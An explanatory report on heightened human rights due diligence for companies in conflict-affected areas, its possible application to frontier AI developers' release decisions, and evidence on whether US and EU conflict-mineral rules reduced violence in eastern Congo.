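# Heightened human rights due diligence as a model for frontier AI deployment decisions

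## What is heightened human rights due diligence?

Heightened human rights due diligence is a procedure for companies that operate in, buy from or sell into places with armed conflict or a serious risk of it. These companies check how their business may harm people's rights, as every company should, and how it may start, worsen or prolong the conflict. The procedure grew out of United Nations standards that cover all industries. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy states, recommends a similar procedure called "enhanced due diligence". Heightened due diligence matters to artificial intelligence (AI) because armies now use AI products in war, and the companies that make those products decide who gets them.

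Places that call for heightened due diligence are usually called "conflict-affected and high-risk areas". The term has no universal definition. *Heightened Human Rights Due Diligence* (Miller, Cechvala and Kaye, 2025), a training guide for the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), cites the definition in the European Union's 2017 regulation on minerals. That definition covers areas at war, fragile areas that have just come out of war, and areas where government has failed and violations of international law are widespread. Because of the third category, a country can qualify before any fighting starts.

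### The UN Guiding Principles

Heightened human rights due diligence builds on the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), a set of 31 principles with commentary. The principles came out of six years of work by John Ruggie, a professor whom the UN Secretary-General had appointed to study the subject. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed them unanimously in June 2011. They are not a treaty, and Ruggie stated in the text that they create no new obligations in international law. *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights*, the UN human rights office's guide to interpreting them, adds that some of their content already has a basis in international or domestic law.

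Ruggie arranged the principles under three "pillars", one of which is the state's duty to protect. A government must take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress abuses by companies on its territory. It is not automatically responsible for what a private company does, but it may breach its own obligations if it fails to take those steps. As Ruggie read the law in 2011, human rights law generally neither required governments to regulate what their companies did abroad nor forbade them from doing so.

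The second pillar is the company's responsibility to respect human rights. It applies to every company, whatever its size or industry, and requires more than obeying local law. It stays the same even if the local government cannot or will not protect people. Doing good elsewhere does not make up for failing to meet it, so a company that poisons a well still has to address that harm even if it also builds a clinic.

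The last pillar is remedy, which means that people a company has harmed need somewhere to take their complaint and some prospect of redress. Courts are central, but Ruggie also included ombudsmen, national human rights institutions and companies' own complaint channels. Redress can be an apology, restitution, money, a fine or an injunction.

Human rights due diligence belongs to the second pillar and has four parts. For example, a company planning a copper mine first assesses the likely harm by finding out who lives downstream, asking them about their concerns and working out what the mine's waste could do to their water. The company then acts on the findings, such as by giving a manager the authority and budget to move the waste pond. Once the mine is open, it tracks the results by testing the river and asking the villagers whether anything has changed. Finally, it communicates by publishing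 enough for outsiders to judge whether its response was adequate.

Human rights due diligence examines risks to people. A company may make it part of its ordinary risk management, but only if it considers more than the risks to itself. If it has too many suppliers or clients to examine them all, it may start with the products, places and clients that pose the most significant risk. Ruggie also wanted companies to start due diligence early, while the parties are still drafting contracts, and to repeat it before every major decision, such as entering a market or launching a product. A developer that offers a new AI model in a new country is doing both.

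### Involvement, severity and leverage

The UN Guiding Principles distinguish three ways a company can be involved in a harm, and what the company should do depends on which one applies. A mining company *causes* harm when its own waste poisons a river. It *contributes* to harm when it lends trucks to soldiers who are driving villagers off the land it wants to mine. A smelter that buys the ore but played no part in the evictions is *directly linked* to them through its supplier.

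The mining company has to stop the poisoning and stop lending the trucks. It should also press the soldiers over any harm that continues, and it has to help remedy the damage from both the waste and the evictions. The smelter should try to prevent or reduce the harm, but it can choose whether to help remedy it. A company criticized for what its customers do therefore has good reason to argue that it was only linked to the harm and did not contribute to it.

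A company that cannot address every harm at once starts with the most severe. Severity depends on how grave a harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can undo it. A gas leak that kills four miners comes before blasting noise that may bother a whole town, because the deaths are grave and permanent while the noise ends when the blasting does. The ranking only compares one company's harms with each other and doesn't set a threshold below which a harm stops counting.

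Leverage is a company's ability to change the conduct of whoever is doing the harm. A smelter that buys half of a mine's output has a lot of leverage, while one that buys a hundredth has very little and may have to gain more by joining with other buyers or offering the mine practical help. If that fails, the company should consider ending the relationship, after weighing the harm that leaving could do. Ruggie made some allowance for "crucial" relationships, which supply something essential for which there is no reasonable alternative. Even then, the worse the abuse, the sooner the company needs to see change. While it stays, it should be able to show what it is doing about the abuse, and it must accept the reputational, financial or legal consequences of staying.

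### How the heightened version arose

Human rights work in war zones long ignored companies. In UNDP's *Business and human rights in conflict* (2022), a lawyer who spent seven years in Bosnia after the war of the 1990s could not remember business coming up in a single discussion with officials or colleagues. Ruggie made conflict a priority, but according to *Corporate and State Responsibilities in Conflict-Affected Areas*, an article on the history of the subject, the issue lost visibility in the years after 2011.

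Under Principle 7, Ruggie's main provision on conflict, governments should engage with companies early, help them assess the risk of abuse, deny public support to a company that is involved in gross abuses and refuses to cooperate, and check that their own laws are adequate. Much of this falls to the company's home government, since a host government at war may have lost control of the territory. Ruggie gave companies less detailed guidance. In his commentary on Principle 23, he told them to treat the risk of complicity in gross abuses as a legal compliance issue and to make sure they do not make the situation worse.

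The principles do not name a separate kind of due diligence for conflict. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, which coordinates work on putting them into practice, acknowledged this in its 2020 report to the UN General Assembly, *Business, human rights and conflict-affected regions* (A/75/212). It reasoned that due diligence under the principles is proportional, so higher risk requires a more complex process, and that Principle 7 starts from the premise that the risk of gross abuses "is heightened in conflict-affected areas". The Working Group concluded that due diligence in those areas should be heightened too, applying to the process a word that Principle 7 uses for the risk.

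The argument from proportionality is hard to fault as far as it goes, because Principle 17 makes the complexity of due diligence depend on the risk of severe harm and on the context. But proportionality alone only justifies doing more of the same checks, more carefully. The Working Group also wanted companies to be conflict-sensitive, meaning they should understand how their activities and the conflict affect each other and limit the damage. A company could accept the call for more care and still object that judging its effect on a war is a different task. The closest support for conflict sensitivity in Ruggie's text is his remark about not making the situation worse.

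The Working Group argued for the addition because an ordinary assessment can approve conduct that feeds a conflict. Security guards may behave impeccably, but their presence can change the local balance and escalate violence. A company may hire in full compliance with human rights standards and still convince one group that it favours another. It may buy land in a simple transaction without looking into the earlier eviction that made the sale possible. In each case, a reviewer who asked only whether the company had violated someone's rights might find nothing wrong. The Working Group concluded that a company in a conflict is never neutral, even if it takes no side.

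In June 2022 the Working Group and UNDP turned this into practical advice in UNDP's *Heightened Human Rights Due Diligence for Business in Conflict-Affected Contexts* (2022). UNDP says that the crises in Myanmar and Ukraine had brought more scrutiny from consumers, journalists and investors, and that companies were asking what they should do. UNDP's *Heightened Human Rights Due Diligence* (2022), a summary of the guide, emphasizes how a company's operations affect people and the war, whereas companies are used to assessing how a war will affect their operations.

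The conflict-sensitive part has since become the core of the definition. In a quiz for trainees, Miller and colleagues define heightened due diligence as a process for assessing and addressing a company's impacts "on human rights and on conflict". They mark as wrong an answer that describes it as human rights due diligence made "more extensive, thorough, and detailed". On their definition, a company that only doubles the length of its usual questionnaire has not done heightened due diligence.

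### Humanitarian law and national contact points

International humanitarian law gives companies both duties and protections during armed conflict, including occupation, but does not apply to riots or protests. It binds armies, armed groups and individuals whose activities are sufficiently connected to the conflict. These individuals can include a company's staff, according to *What private businesses need to know about international humanitarian law* (2024), a post by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and two national societies. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights considers that military, logistical or financial support may be enough of a connection, even if it is given far from the battlefield or without intending to help either side. The rules cover pillage, forced displacement and banned weapons, among other things, and a breach can expose staff or the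 company to criminal or civil liability. The law also forbids direct attacks on a company's civilian staff and property, but staff can lose that protection through what they do, and property through what the company uses it for. Armed conflict already affects the technology industry. *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict* (2026), by Laura Bruun and Marta Bo of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that Iran struck Amazon Web Services data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in early 2026. *Collaboration without over-reliance* (Bruun and Goussac, 2026) describes what the law requires in practice of companies that supply AI to armies as still an open question.

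A national contact point is a government office that hears complaints against companies under the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, a set of non-binding standards. Each government that adheres to the Guidelines must set one up. A trade union, a campaign group or the people harmed can bring a complaint. The office decides whether the complaint merits further examination and, if it does, offers to mediate. It closes the case with a public statement, which may include recommendations. It cannot order compensation, and a company can decline to take part. In armed conflict, as Miller and colleagues note, the Guidelines call on companies to respect humanitarian law and carry out enhanced due diligence. Someone who believes a company failed to carry out this due diligence can therefore complain to a contact point without identifying a law the company broke, though the most they can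 hope for is an agreement or published criticism.

### What a release decision is

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its release decision is its choice of the countries, customers, uses and form of access for a model. The developer decides which countries to serve, which determines whether people and authorities in a country at war can open an account. It decides whether to sell to governments and, if so, to which parts of them, such as a health ministry or an air force. It also writes the terms of use, which might permit translation but forbid selecting targets.

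The form of access determines how much control the developer keeps. With hosted access, the model stays on servers run by the developer or a cloud company, and customers send it requests over the internet. The developer can change the terms or cut a customer off. With open weights, the developer publishes the model's trained parameters for anyone to download, cannot recall them, and may never learn who is using them.

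Sales to governments connect AI developers most directly to war. SIPRI lists reports that AI from private suppliers was used in attacks in Gaza, Iran, Ukraine and Venezuela, though it notes that few cases have been publicly reported so far. Bruun and Bo expect that many of these products will need constant monitoring and updates from the supplier during use, and that armies without the technical knowledge to run them alone will rely on the supplier's advice. In such cases the developer stays involved after the sale and will have to keep deciding whether to continue.

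Frontier developers, like all companies, already fall under the UN Guiding Principles. It is less clear whether the heightened procedure can govern their release decisions. That depends on two separate questions, fit and enforceability. The first is whether a procedure that companies developed for particular places, where they can study a conflict and consult people, can guide the release of a general-purpose model that may reach most of the world in a day. The second is whether anyone can make a developer act differently if it skips the procedure, or carries it out and ignores the result.

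## What does a company have to do, step by step?

A company first decides whether a place calls for heightened due diligence. If it does, the company follows eight steps set out by Miller and colleagues. It analyses the conflict, identifies its own effects on the conflict and on people's rights, ranks those effects and plans what to do about them. It then checks the plan with the people it affects, builds the plan into how managers run the business, tells outsiders what it has done, and repeats the process as conditions change.

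### When the procedure applies

The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights listed four groups of triggers in its 2020 report (A/75/212), drawing on a UN framework for preventing genocide and other atrocity crimes.

| Trigger | What a company should look for |
|---|---|
| Armed conflict and other instability | War at home or in a neighbouring country; irregular changes of government or disputes over power; growing armed, nationalist or radical opposition; threats of foreign intervention; humanitarian crises; acute poverty, mass unemployment or deep inequality between groups |
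| Weak or absent state structures | Courts that are not independent; security forces outside civilian control; high levels of corruption |
| A record of serious violations | Past atrocities without adequate trials, reparations, truth-seeking or reform of the courts and security forces |
| Warning signals | Stockpiles of weapons; emergency laws; interference with vital state institutions; hate speech and the politicization of identity; militias; a state mobilizing against particular groups; bans on communication channels; expulsion of aid groups or journalists |

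The warning signals are useful because mass violence requires weapons, money and organization, which take time to assemble. A company that watches for them can take more care before the violence starts. The triggers still apply after the fighting ends, because the Working Group treats reconstruction as part of the conflict. A government desperate for investment may let companies in before it has laws to protect people from them.

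Miller and colleagues turn the triggers into a checklist of 18 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a foreign force occupies territory or whether people lack police protection from violence. A single yes suggests that the procedure applies, unless the company's activities there are very limited. They advise companies to carry out the procedure when in doubt.

This is a low threshold for requiring a conflict analysis. One question is whether there is evidence of past or ongoing violations of international human rights law, and the answer would be yes for almost every country. A mining company with two sites can manage with a checklist this cautious, but a company with customers in 150 countries would have to analyse conflict in most of them or decide for itself which answers matter.

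### Conflict analysis

The Working Group divides conflict analysis into three steps. The company first identifies the root causes of tension and the events that could set off violence, considering both real and perceived grievances. It then maps the actors, what they want, and their means and opportunities to commit violence. Some are "mobilizers", who rally others to fight or to settle the dispute peacefully. Finally, the company works out how its own operations, products and services affect these tensions or create new ones.

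Miller and colleagues illustrate the analysis with a lightly fictionalized oil project in sub-Saharan Africa. Two peoples, the Swati and the Achur, herd livestock on either side of a disputed county boundary. The root causes of their conflict are competition for water and pasture, and the state's failure to protect either side. Three government commissions have each drawn the boundary in a different place, and nobody has enforced any of them. The actors include herders who raid each other's livestock, criminals who steal it for profit, and politicians who stir up hostility before elections.

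The oil lies in the Swati county, but the company plans to use water from a reservoir in the Achur county. By Swati accounts, Achur groups violently drove Swati people from the reservoir site when the government announced the dam, because they wanted the jobs, contracts and water. A company that knows this history can expect its own jobs and contracts to give both sides a new reason to fight over the boundary. A reviewer who looked only at wages, land titles and pollution could easily miss this risk.

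To link the conflict to its business, the company compares the analysis with a map of its suppliers, distributors and users. Miller and colleagues want the map to identify individual firms where possible, because a firm that belongs to a militia can go unnoticed in a general category such as "local contractors". The evidence should come from interviews and group discussions with people on different sides. Most companies probably lack the staff for this, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge, and may need to hire specialists.

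### Which problems come first

The Working Group adapted the UN Guiding Principles' rule that the most severe harms come first for companies operating in conflicts. A company should start with issues that are salient (among the most serious) for both human rights and the conflict, then address those salient only for the conflict, and then those salient only for human rights. The Working Group put conflict issues ahead of human rights issues because a conflict usually harms more people more severely.

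Its example is an employee's religion. In a peaceful country, this may be a low priority for a company. Where religious divisions contribute to the fighting, the religious make-up of the workforce could convince one side that the company favours the other. The company should then address it before a rights problem that is more severe by the usual measures but unlikely to cause or worsen conflict.

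Applied rigidly, the order gives strange results. If a supplier used forced labour that had nothing to do with the war, and a football pitch the company had paid for made the next village jealous, the company would have to deal with the jealousy before the forced labour.

Miller and colleagues corrected their account of ranking in April 2026, five months after UNDP published their guide. In the revised version, the categories are "not a fixed mitigation queue". Severity decides the order. A company judges severity with the conflict in mind, so a small grievance that could set off fighting counts as severe. This rule is better because it preserves the Working Group's point that minor issues can start major violence, without assuming that every tension will. But it demands more judgement, because the company has to estimate how dangerous each tension is.

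### Local people and armed groups

The Working Group advises companies in volatile places to talk to more outsiders, though they may be tempted to talk to fewer to stay clear of the conflict or avoid lending legitimacy to one group. Reliable information is scarce in these places and people distrust each other, so a company needs to hear from many groups. It also needs to know how they see the situation, even where they are wrong, because a community that mistakenly believes a company favours its rivals may still act on that belief.

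The Working Group's main evidence comes from Colombia's civil war, where an engineering company and an energy company each completed a major project in territory that insurgents controlled. Both spent two years on community development before starting technical work, a delay that few companies would accept before launching a product. Residents later helped the two companies resolve problems, including some that armed groups had caused. Because both cases are hand-picked successes, they show that the approach can work but not how often it does.

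Consultation can also put people in danger, since armed groups sometimes punish anyone who deals with their enemies. Some people may stay silent or give the company a one-sided account to win it over. Miller and colleagues advise checking each account against the rest and asking people whom they trust to speak for them, because chiefs and union leaders do not always represent the views of their communities or members. They also advise starting consultation before violence breaks out, when the company can still build trust. The Working Group adds that companies should look separately at the effects on women and girls, who face a greater risk of sexual violence and often lose access to land.

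Complaint channels need more care too. If the courts have collapsed and local campaign groups have stopped speaking out, a company's own channel may be the only place where people can report abuse. The Working Group wants companies to keep complaints confidential and pass on those they are not equipped to handle. A company's complaints office should not decide a murder case, for example, though it can deal with unpaid wages.

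Companies in war zones often cannot avoid armed groups, which may control an area or run businesses. Helping a group that a government lists as terrorist can lead to criminal charges. The Working Group found that even aid agencies rarely discuss the problem openly, and it acknowledges that its advice rests on personal experience and anecdote. It tells companies to learn each group's aims, territory and local support, and to agree on a strategy in advance so that field staff don't have to improvise. It also suggests that companies share the cost of this research, though most companies think the legal risk rules out sharing.

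UN guidance is inconsistent about illegal contact with armed groups. The Working Group says companies have an interest in telling governments about their dealings with these groups "even when such contact is officially forbidden", which assumes that some companies will make contact despite the ban. Miller and colleagues recommend contact only if it is safe and legal. Their advice protects companies better, but it offers little help to a company whose workers must pass a banned group's checkpoint to reach the plant.

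### Acting on the findings

A solution to one problem can create another. For example, a company that hires more people from one aggrieved village may anger neighbouring villages. Miller and colleagues therefore ask companies to check each plan twice before acting, once with the people it affects and once against the conflict analysis. If a company's conduct has turned two communities against each other, compensation may not reconcile them, and the company may need to pay for mediation.

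The company should then tell outsiders what it has done, but the parties to the conflict will also read what it publishes. A detailed report could provoke them or endanger the people who gave the company information. Miller and colleagues accept that this limits what a company can disclose. But it also gives a company the best excuse for secrecy in the most dangerous places, where outsiders have the most reason to check its work.

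### Responsible exit

The Working Group expects the need to leave to develop gradually, so a company should plan its exit early. Miller and colleagues suggest planning it when the company plans its entry, and they warn that a hasty exit can do as much damage as a late one. Before leaving, the company should ask whether its departure would increase tension or violence, and whether the harm to people would outweigh the benefits.

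A company that exits responsibly gives workers, suppliers and communities reasonable notice. It keeps paying staff during a temporary suspension, or trains them for other work if they will lose their jobs. It protects employees it cannot evacuate and finds someone to take over any services it ran, such as a clinic. If it sells the business, Miller and colleagues also expect it to assess whether the buyer can respect human rights and to request specific safeguards. As an exercise, they ask trainees to judge whether Telenor, a Norwegian telecoms company, left Myanmar responsibly.

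The Working Group calls some companies "captive" because they have little chance of leaving. A shopkeeper whose family lives in the war zone would have to become a refugee. Electronics companies need coltan, and the Working Group estimates that the Democratic Republic of the Congo has 70 per cent of the world's known reserves. The Working Group mostly calls for more research on captive companies, so it offers little help to those already under pressure from a militia.

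### A version for technology companies

*Conflict-Sensitive Human Rights Due Diligence for ICT Companies* (Easterday, 2022) adapts the procedure for information and communications technology. BSR, a business network and consultancy, and JustPeace Labs, a non-profit group, published the toolkit with funding from Google and Meta. The toolkit has nine steps. A company adopts a policy, builds skills across its teams, decides when the procedure applies, assesses the conflict, analyses its impacts, addresses them and communicates its progress. The other two steps, engaging stakeholders and collaborating with the rest of the industry, run alongside these.

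Easterday's procedure has the same core as the UN's, but she pays more attention to products. The Working Group's triggers describe places, while hers also include a company's own decisions, such as entering a market, opening an office, changing a content policy, or releasing a product or feature that parties to a conflict are likely to use or misuse. A company could therefore have to start the procedure even if nothing in the country has changed.

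Easterday proposes that a company with a long list of countries sort them into tiers by risk and spend most of its effort on the riskiest. The company reviews the list at least every quarter, and the tiers monthly or more often where a situation is changing. She warns against putting a country in a low tier just because it brings in few customers. A free product can do serious harm in a country that the company does not count as a market, including to people who have never used it.

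Easterday considers a full human rights impact assessment too slow for risks that emerge rapidly. She recommends that technology companies study in advance how particular products could affect conflict, then use the results to prepare response plans. Those responses can also do harm, since deleting violent posts may destroy evidence of crimes and restricting a service may drive users to a less scrupulous competitor. She accepts that a company may sometimes have to limit free expression to prevent irreversible harm. The Working Group similarly rejects the idea that free speech overrides every other right.

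The toolkit is weakest in how it handles disagreement about priorities. Easterday ranks harms by severity and likelihood and suggests that staff hold workshops on the company's "risk appetite" to decide how much weight each factor gets. But the risks fall on other people, so the employees would be deciding how much danger those people should bear.

The UN documents are just as flexible about when to withhold a product or leave a country as the standard Google and Meta funded. The companies' funding could raise suspicions that they paid for that flexibility, but it is not enough to explain it.

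### Can a company have no effect on a conflict?

The Working Group and Miller and colleagues hold that no business is neutral, though many companies believe they have no effect on the war around them. Nagaivska and Uvarova (2024), in *Companies Operating in Conflict-Affected Environments Without Impacting the Conflict*, start from the opposite position, citing a 2023 UNDP study for the claim that most companies in Ukraine do not influence the conflict itself. UNDP's publications support both sides of the dispute.

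In a passage that Nagaivska and Uvarova quote, UNDP's 2022 guide treats any involvement in an armed conflict as involvement in human rights abuses. A company that admits to affecting a war may therefore have to act on abuses it would rather leave to others, so it has a good reason to deny any effect.

Nagaivska and Uvarova asked whether companies with no influence on the war could carry on with ordinary due diligence. They studied the first year of Russia's full-scale invasion through 26 interviews, including ten with company directors, and questionnaires from 35 companies and 62 residents. They found that the war created serious problems even for companies that had no part in it. Some let each worker decide whether to go to a bomb shelter during an alert, and did not pay for the time spent there. Others planned evacuations without considering relatives who could not easily travel, so employees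 who cared for them, mostly women, stayed in danger. One retailer decided not to evacuate its staff because local people needed its goods.

They concluded that these companies still need heightened due diligence. Their sample is small and many participants volunteered, so it shows that the problems exist but not how common they were. The conclusion may not follow from the findings, because ordinary due diligence already covers workplace safety and discrimination and should become more thorough as the risk grows. A company could accept all the findings and still say that it only needs to do ordinary due diligence better, since none of the findings concerns the company's own effect on the war.

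A simpler argument for starting the heightened procedure is that a company cannot know it has no effect on a conflict until it has analysed the conflict. Beyond this, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Miller and colleagues make an exception for companies whose activities are very limited, and Easterday notes that a technology company may play only a small part in a violent place. It is plausible that every company has some effect on a war and that many of these effects are too small to matter. Neither side offers a way to measure how large an effect has to be to matter.

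Sources also disagree about whether companies should take sides. The Working Group thinks companies cannot be neutral, but it wants them to be impartial and avoid public statements that could seem to support either side. *Heightened Human Rights Due Diligence in Russia and Ukraine*, from the campaign group B4Ukraine, calls on companies to publicly affirm their support for Ukraine's democracy and territorial integrity as part of heightened due diligence.

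The campaigners have a point, since treating an invader and the country it invaded alike ignores who broke the law. UNDP's 2022 guide partly supports them by advising companies to avoid or reduce any connection to the aggressor's war effort when a war is unlawful. A company can do that without making a public declaration that might put its remaining staff at risk.

### No fixed threshold for refusing or leaving

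The procedure sets no point at which a company must turn down a customer or leave a country. The Working Group writes only that "there may come a point" when a company has to decide. Easterday suggests that a company without enough leverage may want to consider leaving, after asking whether vulnerable users depend on its product and whether a worse competitor would replace it. Miller and colleagues do not tell a company to leave even if it cannot prevent, reduce or remedy its harm, and only repeat Ruggie's point that it must accept the consequences of staying.

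There are good reasons for this flexibility, since conflicts differ and a company's departure can hurt people. A rule that forced a phone company out after a set number of abuses might cut off families trying to flee. But without a threshold, two companies can follow every step, reach opposite decisions about the same customer and both claim to have complied. Critics can object if a company skipped the conflict analysis or consulted nobody, but they will find it much harder to show that a company that completed the steps should have refused the customer. The question about competitors adds to the difficulty, because almost any company can name a less careful rival.

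Rules outside the procedure, such as sanctions, laws against financing terrorism and international humanitarian law, set some firm limits, but they leave a lot of harmful business legal. In 2020 the Working Group suggested that governments consider an international agreement to clarify which activities should be off limits to companies in conflicts.

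## Did conflict-mineral rules reduce violence?

Conflict-mineral rules probably did not reduce violence. The United States and the European Union (EU) both have due diligence rules for minerals that may come from conflict areas. Economists have studied the American law's effects in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) for more than a decade. None of the main studies found less violence overall, and most found more of it around gold mines. But they mostly measured the effects of a mining ban and a boycott that came soon after the law passed, years before companies filed any reports. Evidence on due diligence itself is scarcer but more encouraging. In areas with a monitoring programme, mines were less than half as likely to report visits from soldiers.

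The rules cover gold and the "3T" minerals: tin, used in solder; tantalum, used in phone components; and tungsten, used in cutting tools. In eastern Congo, artisanal miners dig for all four by hand or with simple machines, and armed groups charge them for access to the mines or tax what they produce. CSIS's *Dodd-Frank 1502 and the Congo Crisis*, an early think-tank account, cites an estimate that the mineral trade generated between $300 million and $1.4 billion a year. Supporters of regulation reasoned that armed groups would have less money for fighting if manufacturers stopped buying minerals from them.

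### The OECD's five steps

The OECD published its guidance on minerals from conflict-affected and high-risk areas in 2011. The guidance is voluntary, but the American and European rules both draw on it. Under its five steps, a company sets up management systems for its supply chain, identifies the risks, responds to them, arranges independent audits of smelters and refiners, and reports every year. The risks include payments to armed groups, extortion by soldiers, bribery, false statements about a mineral's origin, forced labour and the worst forms of child labour.

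The UN procedure does not specify when a company should end a relationship, but the minerals guidance is stricter about armed groups. In 2024 an industry association reminded smelters that they should disengage wherever there is a reasonable risk that their purchases support an armed group, according to *Conflict Minerals* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO).

Auditors concentrate on smelters because relatively few process the world's supply. A manufacturer may be many tiers from the mine, with about 1,000 suppliers in between. In the Responsible Minerals Assurance Process, an industry programme, independent assessors review a smelter's management and buying practices. The programme lists the smelters that pass, and manufacturers check whether their suppliers' smelters are on the list. But smelters regard the origin of their ore as commercially sensitive, so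 some audit programmes give customers only a risk category or one combined list of countries for all the smelters they audit.

Smelters in turn rely on schemes that trace ore from the mine. The largest for 3T minerals in eastern Congo is the International Tin Supply Chain Initiative (ITSCI), which covered 2,306 mines in four countries by 2020. PRG, IPIS, SFR and Ulula's *Evaluating Due Diligence Programs for Conflict Minerals* (2020), a study led by researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, describes how it works. ITSCI first checks a mine for armed groups, abuses and breaches of mining law. If it approves the mine, government agents oversee the bagging and tagging of the ore to identify its origin. ITSCI then verifies the production data, makes spot checks and logs reported incidents.

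### What the American and European rules require

Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a US financial reform law passed in July 2010, required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to write a disclosure rule. The SEC finished the rule in 2012, and companies began filing in 2014. The rule applies to American and foreign companies that report to the SEC, if they make or hire others to make products that need one of the four minerals.

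Such a company must first make a reasonable inquiry into where the minerals came from. If it has reason to believe they may have come from the DRC or a neighbouring country, and not from scrap, it must carry out due diligence on their source and on whether they benefited armed groups. It must then publish a report, but the rule does not forbid it from buying the minerals.

Judges and officials later weakened the rule. In 2014 a federal appeals court held that forcing companies to declare that their products had not been found "DRC conflict free" violated their freedom of speech. SEC staff then told companies they needed an independent audit only if they chose to call a product conflict free. In 2017 the staff added that they would not recommend enforcement against companies that left out the due diligence part of their filings. Staff guidance does not bind the commissioners, so they can still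 take action. But the 2017 guidance was still in place ahead of the June 2026 filing deadline, according to the legal news service Mondaq.

Companies have therefore had little reason since 2017 to fear punishment for skipping due diligence, but most of those that file still carry it out. GAO examined a random sample of 100 of the 1,017 filings from 2023 and estimated that 94 per cent of the companies had carried out due diligence. An industry source told GAO that companies keep reporting because of market pressure and fear of losing business.

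The sample cannot show how many companies ignored the rule altogether. The number of filings fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022. SEC officials said mergers and companies leaving the stock market might explain the drop, while industry sources suspected that some companies no longer expected penalties.

Some members of Congress want to abolish the rule. A House committee sent a repeal bill, *119 HR 7085 RH* (2026), to the full chamber in March 2026. In June the House Financial Services Committee (2026) asked the President to consider ending the requirements, or at least to revise or waive them. It called them ineffective and a threat to US strategic interests. The Act lets the President end the rule once armed groups no longer take part in and profit from the mineral trade. That condition was not met in 2024, when UN experts found that armed groups controlled the trade in part of North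 Kivu province.

EU Regulation 2017/821 covers companies that import the four minerals or their metals into the EU. It applies to a smelter that buys ore from abroad but not to a shop that imports phones. Since January 2021, these importers have had to carry out due diligence in line with the OECD guidance, according to the Belgian research institute IPIS. The regulation applies to conflict-affected and high-risk areas anywhere in the world, exempts small importers and leaves penalties to national governments. The main studies of violence in Congo use data that end in 2022 or earlier, which is too soon to show what difference the regulation made.

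### What companies disclosed

The American filings rarely show whether a product helped to pay for the war. GAO estimated that 62 per cent of the companies that carried out due diligence in 2023 could not determine whether their minerals came from the DRC or its neighbours. Only 15 per cent could say whether the minerals had benefited armed groups, and all of those companies said the minerals had not. Many companies depend on supplier questionnaires, and an estimated 43 per cent mentioned incomplete or inaccurate answers.

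Some of the law's supporters hoped that disclosure would help consumers and investors make better decisions, but it was never likely to do that well if no company reports that it has paid an armed group. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda cited section 1502 in a speech as evidence that "social change through financial disclosure regulation does not usually work".

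Disclosure may still have changed what companies know and do. The share of filers that could give at least a preliminary answer about the origin of their minerals rose from 49 per cent in 2015 to 63 per cent in 2023. Industry sources told GAO that the rule gave manufacturers a reason to learn about their supply chains and put pressure on smelters. One company removed every smelter that did not meet the audit standard from its supply chain. A few companies also began to report on cobalt, which the rule does not cover.

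### Studies of violence

Most of the studies compare territories in eastern Congo where the Act was likely to affect mining a lot with territories where it was likely to matter less. They check whether violence rose more in the heavily affected territories after July 2010. This comparison accounts for lasting differences between territories, such as terrain, and for events that affected all of them in the same month, such as national elections. The data on violence come from ACLED, an organization that compiles reports of battles and attacks.

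*Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed* (Parker and Vadheim, 2017) was an early study. Nik Stoop, Marijke Verpoorten and Peter van der Windt followed in 2018, Jeffrey Bloem in 2023, and Bok Baik and colleagues in 2024. GAO ran its own analysis for its 2024 report. *The Dodd-Frank Act's Persistent Effect on Violence* (Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent study.

| Study | Data | Main result |
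|---|---|---|
| Parker and Vadheim | 2004–2012 | More looting and violence against civilians; signs that fighting moved from 3T mines towards gold mines |
| Stoop and colleagues | Up to 2015 | Where a territory had an average number of gold mines, battles, looting and attacks on civilians all increased |
| Bloem | Up to 2016 | The probability of conflict roughly doubled |
| Baik and colleagues | 2010–2019 | After filings began in 2014, conflict became less likely in territories with an average number of 3T sites and more likely in those with an average number of gold sites |
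| GAO | July 2004–December 2022 | In affected territories with an average number of gold mines, a violent event in any month became 43 to 95 per cent more likely; no general effect around 3T mines |
| Rockmore and colleagues | July 2004–December 2022 | In the same kind of territory, violent events became 69 per cent more likely and battles 102 per cent more likely; no consistent effect around 3T mines |

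Campaigners against regulation have quoted larger figures. *Dodd-Frank's Conflict-Minerals Rule Increases Violence in the Congo*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, summarizes Parker and Vadheim's results as a 143 per cent increase in violence and a 291 per cent increase in looting. Such percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline. In Rockmore and colleagues' data, the average territory had at least one violent event in 18 per cent of months, so even a large increase would leave most months without one.

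Rockmore and colleagues work for the US government and used nearly the same data and model as GAO, so their results do not independently confirm GAO's. Their text reports more violence in territories with the fewest and the most 3T mines, but their table and GAO's report both show less. Less violence in those territories slightly supports the case for the law, though it is hard to see why territories with a moderate number of mines would not have benefited too.

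The SEC objected to a draft of GAO's report, arguing that the analysis was flawed, that GAO had drawn causal conclusions its data could not support, and that it had blamed the SEC's rule for the effects of the Act. GAO adjusted its model and got much the same results.

The SEC was right to worry about causes, because the method assumes that violence in both sets of territories would have followed similar trends without the Act, as it did before July 2010. M23, a rebel group that UN experts say Rwanda's army supports, captured the capital of North Kivu in 2012 and returned to fighting in late 2021. North Kivu counts as heavily affected, so the estimated effect of the Act could include M23 violence that had nothing to do with minerals policy. Rockmore and colleagues found that the gold effect remained when they excluded data after 2016, but that shorter period still includes the first M23 rebellion.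 However, a rebellion alone would not easily explain why violence rose more in territories with more gold mines.

### The ban and the boycott

Other things changed soon after the Act passed. In September 2010 the Congolese president, Joseph Kabila, banned artisanal mining in Maniema, North Kivu and South Kivu, and the ban lasted until March 2011. In 2011 two coalitions of electronics companies announced that they had stopped buying from smelters that could not prove their minerals had no connection to the conflict. ITSCI did not reach South Kivu and Maniema until 2012 or North Kivu until 2014, so few smelters could have proved this for ore from these provinces, and many buyers left the region.

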